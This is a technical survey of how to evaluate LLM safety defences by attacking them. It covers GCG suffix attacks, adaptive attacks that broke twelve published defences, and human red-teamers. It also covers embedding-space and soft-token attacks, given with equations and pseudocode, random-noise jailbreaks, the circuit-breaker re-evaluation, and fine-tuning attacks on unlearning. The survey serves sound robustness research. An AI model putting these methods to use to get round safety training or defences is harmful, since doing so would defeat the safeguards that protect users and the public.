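These figures are rough. The last two rows are based on 40 and 50 cases, and judge errors may have inflated the success rates with REINFORCE. The miss rates are also for single requests, and a defence may resist an attack on every request for the same reason. Even so, the first row resembles the case of a developer who runs standard GCG on a new defence and sees almost no successes, and there the failures were almost no evidence of robustness. A ratio of 5.6 is more useful, but it would raise a 10% probability of robustness only to 38%.

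Another way to obtain a known solution is to train one into the model. *ToxScreen* (2026) runs GCG on models with a hidden trigger and counts the search as successful only if it recovers that trigger. This is stricter than a robustness test should be, because different tokens with the same effect would also be a successful attack. If the trigger works only as an exact combination of tokens, the gradient may also provide no information about how to reach it, and then even an attack that is good at finding jailbreaks would fail.

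### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Known-solution tests measure how well an attack searches a fixed set of inputs, but not whether a successful attack lies outside that set. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences with several very different kinds of attack. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

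Nasr and colleagues used three kinds of automated attack. The gradient attack was standard GCG. The reinforcement-learning attack trained a language model to write better attack text based on scores for its earlier attempts. The search attack used a language model to rewrite the most promising attempts, as in an evolutionary algorithm. For each defence, the team chose the methods they expected to work best and checked the successes by hand.

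| Kind of defence | Defence | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text added to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Search | Above 95% |
| | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| | RPO | GCG | 96% |
| Training against attacks | Circuit breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | Search | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Search | Above 90% |
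| | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Check hidden from the attacker | MELON | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |
| | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

The benchmarks differ, so the numbers can't be used to rank the defences. Many of the earlier low rates also came from fixed lists of old attack texts. Meta-SecAlign's reported rate of 2% was measured this way, so it isn't evidence about GCG. Data Sentinel's developers did test against GCG and reported that the defence caught nearly every attack, but the reinforcement-learning attack bypassed it in every case, a weakness the GCG test had not revealed.

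Nasr and colleagues judge current gradient attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommend attacks that work on text directly. They argue that small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects, and that converting a promising vector back into a token often loses what made it promising. But their own experiments hardly test this judgement, because they ran GCG on only one defence, RPO, where GCG did almost as well as reinforcement learning.

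RPO adds an optimised piece of text to the prompt and doesn't change the model's weights. Much the same types of attack worked with RPO as without it, so GCG was in effect attacking a nearly undefended model. GCG's 96% success rate against RPO therefore doesn't show that it would have broken circuit breakers or Data Sentinel, and these experiments don't show that it would have failed against the other 11 defences either. There is separate evidence for Meta-SecAlign, since the tuned gradient attacks in *Claudini* did well against it on the simpler goal of printing one fixed word.

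### Human testers

Nasr and colleagues also held a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On a selected subset of the cases, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in every case, including those the search attack missed. This compares one algorithm with the combined efforts of a crowd, so it doesn't show that a typical human tester is better than the algorithm.

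An older study found a larger gap. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) used experienced, hired testers to attack four defences built on Llama-3-8B. The testers saw only a chat window and had up to 30 minutes per attempt, and at most three people tried each request. Reviewers and a language model then checked the successes. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks, including GCG and AutoPrompt, with default settings on the three defences with public weights. They counted a request as broken if any of the six succeeded.

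The human success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the six attacks combined. On the fourth defence, Cygnet, the testers reached 70.4%, whereas its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks. A successful attempt took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

These results don't prove that GCG overlooked a working suffix. About 92% of the successful human attacks needed more than one message, and GCG only adds tokens to a single message. Perhaps no 20-token suffix would have worked on some of those requests. GCG's failure would then accurately reflect the chatbot's resistance to short suffixes but give a misleading picture of its overall robustness, because a user can keep talking. Li, Han and colleagues warn against a direct comparison, since the two kinds of attacker had different access and different limits. They suggest restricting human testers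 to one message, which would help to show whether GCG searched poorly or was limited to the wrong kind of attack.

Automated results may not rank defences correctly. Cygnet appeared more robust than circuit breakers under automated attack, but human testers broke it more often. The automated figures for Cygnet come from its developers' own tests, so this single case is only suggestive.

Human testers also miss successful attacks, and how often they do depends on who they are. When Li, Han and colleagues tested a model trained to forget specialised biology, their testers lacked the background to make progress in 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit and ended the experiment after 240 hours of work. They estimate that human testing costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks, so a developer can't run it on every version of every defence.

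### Whether better optimisation would help

Rando and colleagues conclude from this record that optimisation no longer plays the role for language models that it played for image models. They argue that it cannot find the best attacks, which often rely on invented personas, long conversations or social engineering. No one knows how to express such attacks as a loss over a few tokens.

Rando and colleagues' comparison of discrete optimisation with random search is too strong if taken literally. They support it with earlier papers instead of new measurements, and one of those papers introduced an attack based on random search. *Claudini* tested that attack without its handwritten prompt, and the attack ended at a mean loss of 12.33, no better than guessing the target tokens uniformly at random. GCG reached a loss of 4.43 with the same compute, which shows that gradients help a great deal when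 the goal is to make the model produce a fixed string.

The claim holds up better for jailbreaks. Random token swaps guided by the REINFORCE objective beat ordinary GCG on Llama-3, so the gradient mattered less than the choice of objective. Schwinn and colleagues note that the original random-search attack reached a success rate near 100% by combining optimisation with attacks designed by people. Its failure without the handwritten prompt suggests that the prompt accounted for much of that success.

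*Claudini* takes a more favourable view of white-box optimisation. It argues that existing attacks have a lot of unused potential, and that a robustness claim isn't credible unless the defence survives attacks that AI agents have developed and tuned. That is a much stronger minimum test than GCG with its published settings. The jump from 82% to 100% on Meta-SecAlign supports the argument, because it came from better optimisation alone.

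Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate what a successful attack shows from what a failed one shows. A minimum test only has to expose bad defences, and a tuned white-box attack can do that even if it misses the attacks a skilled person would find. Rando and colleagues are mainly concerned with worst-case robustness, and to measure that, a failed attack has to be good evidence that the model is robust. The evidence supports them here, since even the best published attack missed 18% of the solvable cases on Meta-SecAlign, where the target output was one fixed word and no judge was needed.

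Researchers still disagree about whether stronger optimisation would find the cases that only humans find now. A direct test would take requests that people have got models to answer over several messages and run the best agent-written attacks on them within a single message. If the attacks succeeded, the gap between human and automated attacks would be a search problem that more research could solve. If they kept failing, evaluators would need attacks that work across several messages, however good token search became.

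### Token attacks and the requirements for a default

Token attacks fall short of PGD most clearly in reliability. GCG breaks Vicuna almost every time but does so less consistently on Llama-3, so an evaluator can't rely on it to succeed even when no defence has been added. A plateau in the loss doesn't show that the search is finished, because different algorithms level off at different losses on the same model. The attacks also take a lot of compute, and the settings that work best on one model can work poorly on another.

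Limiting the attacker to a 20-token suffix is artificial, but it is less of a problem than it may seem. The limit of 8/255 on changes to each pixel was also artificial, and a model that fails under either limit will also fail against less restricted attackers. Rando and colleagues mention fixed-length jailbreaks as a possible simplified research problem. However, PGD was strong enough that a model's survival within the limit was informative, and GCG is not.

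The hidden-key models that Schwinn and colleagues propose could provide the missing sanity check. An evaluator could train a copy of the defended model to reveal its key when given certain suffixes, then run the same attack with the same budget on the copy and the original. If the attack found 95% of the planted suffixes, its failure on the original would be about 20 times as likely if the original had no working suffix as if it had one. If the attack found 40%, its failure would be 1.7 times as likely. These ratios would hold only for suffix attacks, and only if the planted suffixes were about as hard to find as natural ones.

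## How embedding-space attacks work

Token attacks are slow and unreliable largely because they have to produce text. An embedding-space attack optimises vectors at the model's input and never converts them back to tokens, so small gradient steps work much as they do on images. The vectors can't be typed into a chat window, so an attacker has to run the model and feed them in directly. They are also useless on other models, because each model has its own embeddings.

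### The algorithm

The usual version appends several soft tokens to a prompt. A soft token is an optimised vector that takes the place of an embedding but need not match any real token. The attacker chooses a target string and tries to lower the same token-forcing loss as in GCG. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, use this update:

$$e^{t+1} = e^{t} - \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{e}\, \mathcal{L}\left(E(x) \,\|\, e^{t},\; y\right)\right)$$

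Here $E(x)$ is the embeddings of the fixed text, $e^t$ is the soft tokens after $t$ steps, $y$ is the target and $\alpha$ is the step size. The symbol $\|$ appends the soft tokens to the text. Unlike PGD on images, the update subtracts the step, because the attacker wants a lower loss, and has no projection, because the vectors may move any distance.

With the settings from an earlier version of *Soft Prompt Threats*, a run looks like this:

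```
e = embeddings of 20 placeholder tokens
repeat 200 times:
    g = gradient of loss(prompt followed by e) with respect to e
    e = e - 0.001 * sign(g)
    every 10th step: generate an answer and save it
return the saved answers
```

An embedding in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, so 20 soft tokens give the attacker 81,920 numbers to adjust, and every step changes all of them. In the earlier toy example, the loss was lowest at v = 1, where there was no token. An embedding attack with a step size of 0.25 moves from 0 to 1 in four steps and can stay there.

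The 200 steps take 200 forward and 200 backward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, the total equals 600 forward passes, not counting the saved answers. GCG with its original settings needs the equivalent of about 257,500 forward passes.

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that the attack also worked without the sign function but needed about ten times as many steps.

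Even when the loss is low, an attack's success rate depends on when the attacker stops. An attacker can stop as soon as the model produces the target, or continue the attack and test more answers. In the earlier version of *Soft Prompt Threats*, attacks with 20 soft tokens succeeded on 68.5% of requests to Llama-2 when only the first answer with the target counted, and on 100% when any tested answer counted. With one soft token, the rates were 53.8% and 89.4%. These figures count every answer without a refusal phrase as a success.

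### What the attacker may change

Attacks that use the same gradient update can test different things. Adding soft tokens leaves the user's request intact. An attack on the request's own embeddings can adjust more values, but it may change what the request means. If every input vector can move any distance, the original request no longer constrains the attack, and the test shows only whether some input makes the model produce the target.

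Some attacks therefore limit how far the embeddings can move. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* keeps the perturbed prompt within a fixed distance ε of the original, as in PGD, and compares methods by the number of successful attacks per second. In its training procedure, *Semantic Overlays* (2026) lets an attacker move the embeddings of an injected instruction by up to twice the average length of an embedding. Embeddings in the surrounding passage may move by only 0.05 times the average length, and each must stay closer to its original token's embedding than to any other token's.

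The looser of these limits restricts very little. Two vectors of average length are at most twice that length apart, so if the limit applies to each vector separately, the attacker can turn any embedding of average length into any other of that length. Limits on embeddings also lack the justification that limits on images have, because nobody has established how far an embedding can move and still keep its meaning.

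The step size and number of steps can limit how far an attack moves an embedding, even when no limit is stated. With a step size of 0.001, 200 steps can change each number in an embedding by at most 0.2. If the nearest successful vector is further away than that, the attack will fail even if the gradient points towards it.

The attacker also chooses whether to optimise for one request or for many. An individual attack finds separate vectors for each request. A universal attack looks for one set of soft tokens that minimises the average loss over $N$ requests:

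$$\min_{e} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\left(E(x_i) \,\|\, e,\; y_i\right)$$

An individual attack is the better test of whether any request is safe from attack. A universal attack tests whether the same vectors disable refusals in general, so the evaluator must test them on requests not used in the optimisation. Optimising the vectors for longer can make them less effective. On Vicuna, 20 universal soft tokens succeeded on 97.7% of requests at some point in the run but on 71.2% after the last step.

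### Results from 2023 and 2024

The first embedding-space results for chatbots were already much better than token attacks. In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues made Llama-2-7B-Chat produce the target opening for every AdvBench request, using an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes. They didn't limit how far the attack could move the embeddings. The result covers only the opening, and in some cases the model then repeated the same phrase instead of answering.

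Their 2024 tests used a judge and requests from HarmBench. Individual attacks succeeded on 100% of requests for all five models compared, including two with circuit breakers, and for Llama-3-70B. They took an average of 1.1 to 1.4 seconds of computing time, compared with roughly 210 to 2,200 seconds for the token attacks. The comparison of success rates is less fair, because the embedding attack could succeed with any of 20 answers per request, while the token attacks ran with their original settings.

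Universal attacks nearly matched these results. Schwinn and colleagues optimised soft tokens on half of the requests and tested them on the other half. The attacks succeeded on 91.6% of the new requests to Llama-2, and on 97.5% and 96.3% for the Mistral and Llama-3 models with circuit breakers.

An attacker who has the model's weights could fine-tune them instead. Fifty steps of fine-tuning removed Llama-2's refusals for 88.8% of the test requests. The universal attack reached the same rate after nine steps and 91.6% after 20, and it needed less memory. Its lead in steps was much smaller in the earlier version of the paper, which used a different benchmark. There, the attack took 30 steps to reach the same rate and 90 to reach 93.6%.

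The answers stayed fluent under attack, even though the soft tokens match no words. All models gave answers with lower perplexity under attack, meaning the text was more predictable to a language model. Repetitive text also has low perplexity, so this doesn't prove that the answers were useful. Lower attack losses were associated with more toxic answers, which suggests that the optimisation was moving the model in the intended direction.

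Converting the attack to text by replacing each adversarial embedding with the nearest real token did not produce an effective attack. Schwinn and colleagues then used the embedding attack to make Llama-2 write text attacks on itself, which it normally declined to do. It wrote 200 for each request, and these succeeded on 43.6% of requests.

### Optimising the prompt's own embeddings

The earlier version of *Soft Prompt Threats* avoided changing the request's embeddings for fear of degrading the answers. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, tested whether this concern was justified. Their attack adds no tokens. It optimises the embeddings of the existing prompt for 100 steps and adds a penalty to the loss for moving away from the originals:

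$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}(e, y) + \lambda \, \lVert e - E(x) \rVert_2^2$$

If the model still refuses, the attack restarts from the original embeddings with a longer target that also includes the beginning of a structured answer, such as a heading. It makes up to four such passes. On all four models tested, converting each final vector to its nearest token recovered the original text exactly. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern in another setting, where perturbations shifted the embedding vectors on every task but changed no nearest token.

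A vector can stay close to its token's embedding and still change what the model does. Because the successful vectors stay this close, rounding them to text returns the original prompt, which the model refuses.

The answers mostly stayed on topic. Two judges agreed that 63.6% were harmful answers to the request, and they disagreed on another 13.9%. About 19% avoided the refusal phrases without giving harmful content, for example by changing the subject or listing empty headings.

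The AdvBench comparison with added soft tokens is harder to interpret:

| Model | Soft tokens, both judges | Prompt embeddings, up to four passes, both judges | Soft tokens, no refusal phrase | Prompt embeddings, first pass, no refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 46% | 79% | 70% | 48% |
| Llama-2 7B | 49% | 72% | 41% | 22% |
| Qwen3 4B | 18% | 73% | 19% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 18% | 76% | 83% | 62% |

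The judges rated the new attack clearly more successful than the soft-token attack on every model, but it had up to four passes, compared with one for the soft-token attack. After the first pass, the new attack had produced fewer answers without a refusal phrase than the soft-token attack on three of the four models. Li and colleagues don't give the judges' figures for that stage. The advantage may therefore come from the extra passes and better targets rather than the choice of vectors.

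Under soft-token attack, Llama-3.2 also avoided refusal phrases far more often (83% of the time) than it gave a harmful answer (18%). Soft tokens are easier to optimise, but they evidently still have the problem that GCG has with fixed openings.

### Random noise instead of gradients

An even simpler attack uses no optimisation. Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, add Gaussian noise to the prompt's embeddings, generate an answer, and try again with new noise if the answer is safe. They first tune the amount of noise for each model on a small sample of requests, because with too little the model still refuses and with too much it produces nonsense.

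The researchers tested six small open models on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and got at least one unsafe answer to every request from every model. Claude Opus 4.6 classified the answers, and the researchers read every answer it marked unsafe. The table gives the share of requests with at least one unsafe answer. The limit is 20 answers per request in every column except the last, which has no fixed limit.

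| Model | No attack | Soft tokens | Noise, 20 tries | Noise, more tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8% | 58% | 100% | – |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13% | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 75% | 100% | – |
| GLM-4 9B | 56% | 88% | 100% | – |
| SmolLM3 3B | 97% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 70% | 100% | – |

This result shows that an attacker can break the refusals of ordinary small models without gradients. On Llama-3.1, noise raised the rate from 8% to 100% with the same number of answers, so repeated sampling alone can't explain the increase. The results for the last two models give little evidence about noise, because those models answered nearly everything without it. Some requests that succeeded only with noise were fairly mild, such as one for a bot that recommends investments.

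It doesn't follow that gradients are unnecessary for a robustness test. Dubey and colleagues tested no models with circuit breakers or similar defences. Their attack also only has to disturb a refusal, and many different disturbances may do that. Making a model produce one particular string is a much narrower goal. For a small step of length $\rho$ in $N$ dimensions, the changes in loss are approximately

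$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{gradient}} = -\rho\,\lVert g \rVert \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} \approx \pm\frac{\rho\,\lVert g \rVert}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $g$ is the gradient. With 81,920 numbers to adjust, a random step typically changes the loss by 1/286 as much as a step of the same length along the gradient, and half the time it changes it in the wrong direction.

Noise is most useful as a check on the gradient attack. As with PGD, if a gradient attack does worse than random sampling, the attack is probably at fault. The soft-token attack did much worse than noise on Llama-3.1. On Mistral it did worse than no attack, even though an attacker who can choose any vectors could have left the model's behaviour unchanged. Dubey and colleagues present these figures as evidence for their method, but the figures also suggest that the soft-token baseline was poorly configured.

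### The circuit-breaker evaluation

The same kind of fault made a prominent defence look far stronger than it was. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed training a model to disrupt its own internal states when it starts to produce harmful output. The training compares the model's internal vectors $h$ with those of a frozen copy, $h_{\text{orig}}$, and minimises two losses:

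$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max\left(0, \cos(h_{\text{orig}}, h)\right) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} = \lVert h_{\text{orig}} - h \rVert_2$$

On harmful text, the first loss pushes the new vectors towards being at right angles to the old ones, so that the model can no longer use them to continue. On harmless text, the second loss keeps the vectors where they were. The aim is to block harmful output whatever the input, instead of training the model against particular attacks.

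Circuit breakers reduced GCG's success rate from 88.7% to 11.2% on Mistral 7B and from 44.5% to 2.5% on Llama-3 8B, with little effect on general ability. Zou and colleagues also tried an embedding attack with no distance limit, as a stand-in for the worst case. It succeeded on 15.7% of requests to the defended Mistral and 9.6% to the defended Llama-3.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, were suspicious of the low success rates that had looked like excellent evidence of robustness to such a strong attack. Unrestricted attacks on continuous inputs had reached 100% success in other fields. Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the attack.

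The original attack used plain gradient descent, and its results depended heavily on the learning rate, the number that multiplies the gradient. The vectors hardly move when the gradient is tiny and overshoot when it is large. Schwinn and Geisler switched to signed gradient descent, which always takes a step of the same size.

The original attack started from the embeddings of one repeated character. The model would produce the target opening and then keep repeating that character, so the attack reached its objective without getting an answer. Schwinn and Geisler instead started from the embeddings of a meaningful sentence. They used the first sentence they tried and did no further tuning.

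The original attack tested one answer per request. Schwinn and Geisler generated an answer after every five optimization steps, 20 in total, and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. Testing more answers helps the attacker because, as with GCG, the lowest loss may not produce the best answer.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, without circuit breakers | 92.1% | 80.4% |
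| Original attack, with circuit breakers | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| New optimiser and starting point, 20 answers | 100% | 100% |

The first two changes add no computation, and together they raised the success rate more than threefold on Mistral and fivefold on Llama-3. Schwinn and Geisler don't report how much each contributed.

The final increase to 100% is somewhat less certain, because 20 answers give the judge 20 chances to make a mistake. In a manual check, Schwinn and Geisler found one false success, but the same request also had several real successes. They also found that three of 20 answers marked as failures were successes. The true rate may be slightly below 100%, but the rates of 57.2% and 51.7% don't depend on repeated answers and already contradict the original conclusion.

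### Embedding attacks as a sanity check

The first row of that table was already a sign that the original attack was weak. Even without circuit breakers, the attack failed on about 8% of requests to Mistral and 20% of requests to Llama-3. On the same Llama-3 model, it did worse than writing the opening of the answer for the model, which succeeded 84.9% of the time. The revised attack succeeded on every request to three models without circuit breakers.

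Schwinn and Geisler conclude that embedding attacks can serve as a sanity check, and that evaluators should be cautious about reporting high robustness to unrestricted ones. This partly restores a test from image research, where researchers removed the perturbation limit and required attacks to succeed 100% of the time. The test has a weaker basis for language models. An unrestricted image attack can erase the picture, which leaves any classifier guessing, but no similar argument guarantees that every language model has input vectors that produce a harmful answer. A model that gave the same refusal to every input would resist all attacks, and a model without the relevant knowledge couldn't supply it.

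An evaluator can partly check that an attack works by giving it a harmless target. If the defended model repeats a sentence when a user asks it to, some input produces that sentence. An attack that can change every vector of an equally long prompt, with no distance limit, should also be able to produce it. If it fails, the optimiser, step size, starting point or number of steps is at fault. Passing this test doesn't show that the attack will find harmful answers, because that also depends on the objective and on how many answers the evaluator tests. For example, the attack used against circuit breakers could already produce its target opening and still fail after that.

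## Whether embedding attacks bound what token attacks can do

Suppose an evaluator runs a well-configured embedding attack on a defended model. The attack can make the model repeat any harmless sentence, so the optimiser works, but it never gets a harmful answer. The attack could use any vectors, including those of real tokens, so it seems to follow that no text would have worked either. If this inference is sound, embedding attacks give evaluators an upper bound on what token attacks can do, with a small fraction of the compute of a GCG run.

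### The argument and its premises

The inference needs three premises:

1. Every sequence of tokens is also a sequence of embeddings, so the best embedding attack of a given length does at least as well as the best token attack of that length.
2. The optimiser comes close to the best embedding attack.
3. The evaluator judges both attacks by the same criterion.

If all three hold, a failed embedding attack rules out token attacks of the same length.

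Premise 1 is a fact about sets. Let $S(e)$ be the chance of success when the attacker appends $k$ vectors $e$, each with $d$ numbers, and let $\mathcal{T}$ be the vocabulary. Then

$$\max_{e \in \mathbb{R}^{k \times d}} S(e) \;\ge\; \max_{s \in \mathcal{T}^{k}} S(E(s))$$

The left side allows every set of vectors, while the right side allows only those that match tokens, so the maximum on the right can't be larger.

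However, the inequality compares true optima, which nobody observes. Let $V_{\text{token}}$ be the share of requests for which some suffix of $k$ tokens works, and $V_{\text{emb}}$ the share for which some $k$ vectors work. If the judge makes no mistakes, the measured success rates satisfy

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{token}} \le V_{\text{token}} \le V_{\text{emb}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{emb}} \le V_{\text{emb}}$$

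An evaluator can't rely on $\text{ASR}_{\text{emb}}$ as a ceiling on $V_{\text{token}}$, because the upper bound is the true optimum $V_{\text{emb}}$, and the measured rate can only underestimate it. Computing the worst case exactly is intractable for most practical models, as Schwinn and colleagues note. The original embedding attack had a success rate of 9.6% on Llama-3 with circuit breakers, and the better-configured attack showed that using this rate as a bound would have been wrong by about 90 percentage points.

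### Token attacks that fall outside premise 1

An attack with 20 soft tokens covers only suffixes of exactly 20 tokens. Strictly speaking, it doesn't cover shorter ones, because the surplus vectors stay in the input and may have an effect whatever their values. This is a minor problem, since extra vectors usually help the attacker. Missing longer prompts is more serious, because a human tester can write a page of text.

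The position of the soft tokens also matters. Soft tokens at the end don't change the wording of the request, but a person can reword it, and some token attacks insert tokens at the front or in the middle. An evaluator can cover rewordings of the same length by optimising every vector in the prompt.

Conversations are harder to cover because the attacker can adapt the second message to the model's first answer, which also becomes part of the model's input. An embedding attack on the last message alone misses anything the attacker could have changed by sending different earlier messages. An attack that could set every vector in the transcript would cover all conversations of that length, but only when success depends on the final answer. It would not cover an attacker who collects the forbidden material in pieces, one per answer.

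A distance limit can keep an embedding attack from reaching any other token. In the toy example with tokens at 0, 1 and 3, an attack that can move a vector at most 0.5 from 0 never reaches another token, so its failure doesn't show that any token swap would fail. *Semantic Overlays* deliberately sets its limit on the surrounding passage so that the attack can't reach other tokens there.

The premise also fails if the embedding attack is universal and the token attack is individual. For example, token attacks could succeed on every request by using a different suffix for each, even if no single set of embedding vectors works on more than 10% of the requests.

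### How close the optimiser comes

Embedding attacks often come close to the optimum of the token-forcing loss. That loss can't fall below zero, so an evaluator can see how much lower it could go. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) reports embedding attacks on ten checkpoints of a model during fine-tuning on harmless data. The mean final loss was about 0.00099 at every checkpoint, after 109 to 116 steps on average. The values are so uniform that the attack probably stopped as soon as the loss fell below 0.001, where a typical target token has a probability of 99.9%.

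The success rate has no such reference point. Nobody knows the highest $S(e)$ for a given request, so when an attack fails, an evaluator can't tell whether no vectors can break the model or the optimiser missed the ones that do.

Premise 2 is therefore hardest to defend when an embedding attack fails, which is the only case where the conclusion would be useful. If the attack succeeds on every request, the bound is 100% and rules nothing out. A failure may be due to a defence that masks gradients. Masking doesn't affect attacks that rewrite text without using gradients, so they may well succeed on the same model.

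For single-token suffixes, an evaluator can test exactly whether an embedding attack reaches a loss at least as low as the best token's. Computing the loss for all 32,000 tokens takes 32,000 forward passes, an eighth of a standard GCG run, and finds the true optimum over tokens. If an attack with one soft token ends at a higher loss than that optimum, its optimiser fell short. Passing this test is encouraging but doesn't prove that the optimiser would succeed with 20 tokens, where exhaustive search is impossible.

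An evaluator can also start the embedding attack from the best suffix a token attack has found and count that suffix as the first attempt. The embedding ASR then can't be lower than that token attack's ASR, but it can still be lower than the ASR of a stronger token attack that nobody has run.

An evaluator would do better to measure the embedding attack's miss rate, as with token attacks, than to rely on the premise. The evaluator would take requests that token attacks or human testers have already broken on similarly defended models and count how many the embedding attack misses. If it misses none of 100, its miss rate is probably below 3%, so a failed embedding attack would have a likelihood ratio of at least 33 in favor of robustness.

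### When the criteria differ

Published comparisons often violate premise 3. They may allow an embedding attack 20 answers and a token attack one, or use different judges for the two attacks.

The bound also fails when the attack optimises one quantity and the evaluator counts another. The set argument guarantees that the lowest loss over all vectors is no higher than the lowest loss over tokens, but not that the vectors with the lowest loss succeed more often. In the earlier kettle poem example, the suffix with the lower loss succeeded much less often. If that suffix had come from an embedding attack and the other had been ordinary text, the text would have succeeded more often despite its higher loss.

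### A comparison on 65 models

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the largest comparison for checking whether measured embedding results behave like a bound in practice. They studied unlearning, which trains a model to lose a particular body of knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to suppress biology knowledge with both beneficial and dangerous uses, and kept eight checkpoints from each method. One other public model brought the total to 65.

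An attack's success was the rise it caused in a model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test, so no judge was needed. The original model scored 70%. The best checkpoint from each unlearning method scored between 24% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Che and colleagues ran five attacks on the input: GCG, AutoPrompt, a search guided by how predictable the text is, a language model that wrote and revised suffixes, and one handwritten prompt. They also ran six "model tampering" attacks, which changed the model's internal vectors or weights: an embedding attack, a similar attack on the vectors at the fifth layer, pruning (setting the least important 15% of the weights to zero), and three kinds of fine-tuning. All the attacks were universal, so that a rise in accuracy would reflect recovered knowledge and not an input that forces one particular answer.

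The table compares the tampering attacks with the input attacks. The figures come from Che and colleagues' paper, as reproduced in *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI.

| Tampering attack | Correlation with input attacks | Input attacks beaten | Average strength relative to input attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding attack | 0.58 | 54% | 0.99 times |
| Attack on fifth-layer vectors | 0.66 | 72% | 2.94 times |
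| Pruning | 0.87 | 20% | 0.17 times |
| Fine-tuning on general text | 0.84 | 51% | 1.72 times |
| Fine-tuning on biology papers, better of two kinds | −0.16 | 98% | 8.12 times |

The correlations compare each attack with the best input attack on each model. The 98% matches 64 of 65 models, so the third column probably uses the same comparison. If so, the embedding attack beat the best input attack on about 35 models and did not on about 30. An evaluator who treated the embedding attack's result as an upper bound on input attacks would have been wrong on many of these models.

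This doesn't contradict the set argument, because the experiment didn't meet the argument's conditions. Che and colleagues limited how far the vectors could move, and they changed only the vectors of a fixed introductory sentence before each question. At least one of the input attacks put its tokens between the question and the answer choices, where the embedding attack couldn't change anything. They also optimised the attacks on 64 questions held out from the test, and the vectors that work best on those may not work best on the test questions. The experiment tests the kind of embedding attack that an evaluator might run, and that attack's success rate was not an upper bound on the success rate of the input attacks.

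The correlation of 0.58 means that models more vulnerable to the embedding attack also tended to be more vulnerable to prompts. The input attacks predicted each other better, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, although the two sets of figures weight the models differently. The embedding attack still added information, because the group of three attacks that predicted the strongest input attack with the smallest error combined it with two input attacks that use no gradients.

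All 65 models are versions of one model, and the eight checkpoints from each method come from the same training run, so they are less varied than 65 independently trained models would be. Che and colleagues say this is why their significance values are not formal tests.

### Fine-tuning as a worst-case test

Fine-tuning came much closer to behaving like a bound. For each model, Che and colleagues took the better result from two fine-tuning methods, one that updated all the weights and one, LoRA, that trained only small matrices added to the model. This result matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. They compare the approach to structural engineering, where designers make a building withstand several times the load it will carry.

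They also tested the method against prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Only the authors affiliated with the institute knew how these attacks worked, which makes this a fairer test of how the method handles unfamiliar attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models, so the number of exceptions rose from one to five. The embedding attack's correlation also weakened, and only pruning and fine-tuning on general text still correlated clearly.

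Tampering could raise scores much more than prompts did. The model with circuit breakers scored 26% without an attack, 28% under the best input attack and 66% under the best tampering attack. Testing it with prompts alone would have suggested that the knowledge was gone.

Most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights before fine-tuning. One version of the fine-tuning took a single training step on 64 papers outside the hazardous set, and this raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. One step on other papers is unlikely to teach that much. Some of the other runs used papers from the suppressed field, so they might have taught the model the material again instead of uncovering it.

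However, no set-inclusion argument connects a few steps of fine-tuning to prompts. A small weight change can't necessarily reproduce the effect of every prompt, so the ordering is an empirical regularity that can fail. It failed on the original model, which had nothing to recover. The best input attack reached 75% there, and the best tampering attack reached 71%.

The input attacks were also weak. Che and colleagues report that GCG used 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes and 10 to 50 backward passes, or 10 to 50 steps instead of the usual 500. They generally reported the mean result of the gradient-based input attacks, not the best one. Stronger token attacks might have produced more than one exception.

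A smaller experiment on jailbreaks supports this concern. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five input attacks on eight of nine models, and the exception was a model trained to comply with everything. But fine-tuning did not generally beat Cascade, a commercial multi-message attack. The fine-tuned models had received only single messages, so the stronger attack was again outside the range of the test. With only nine models, the experiment showed no clear correlation between tampering and the five input attacks.

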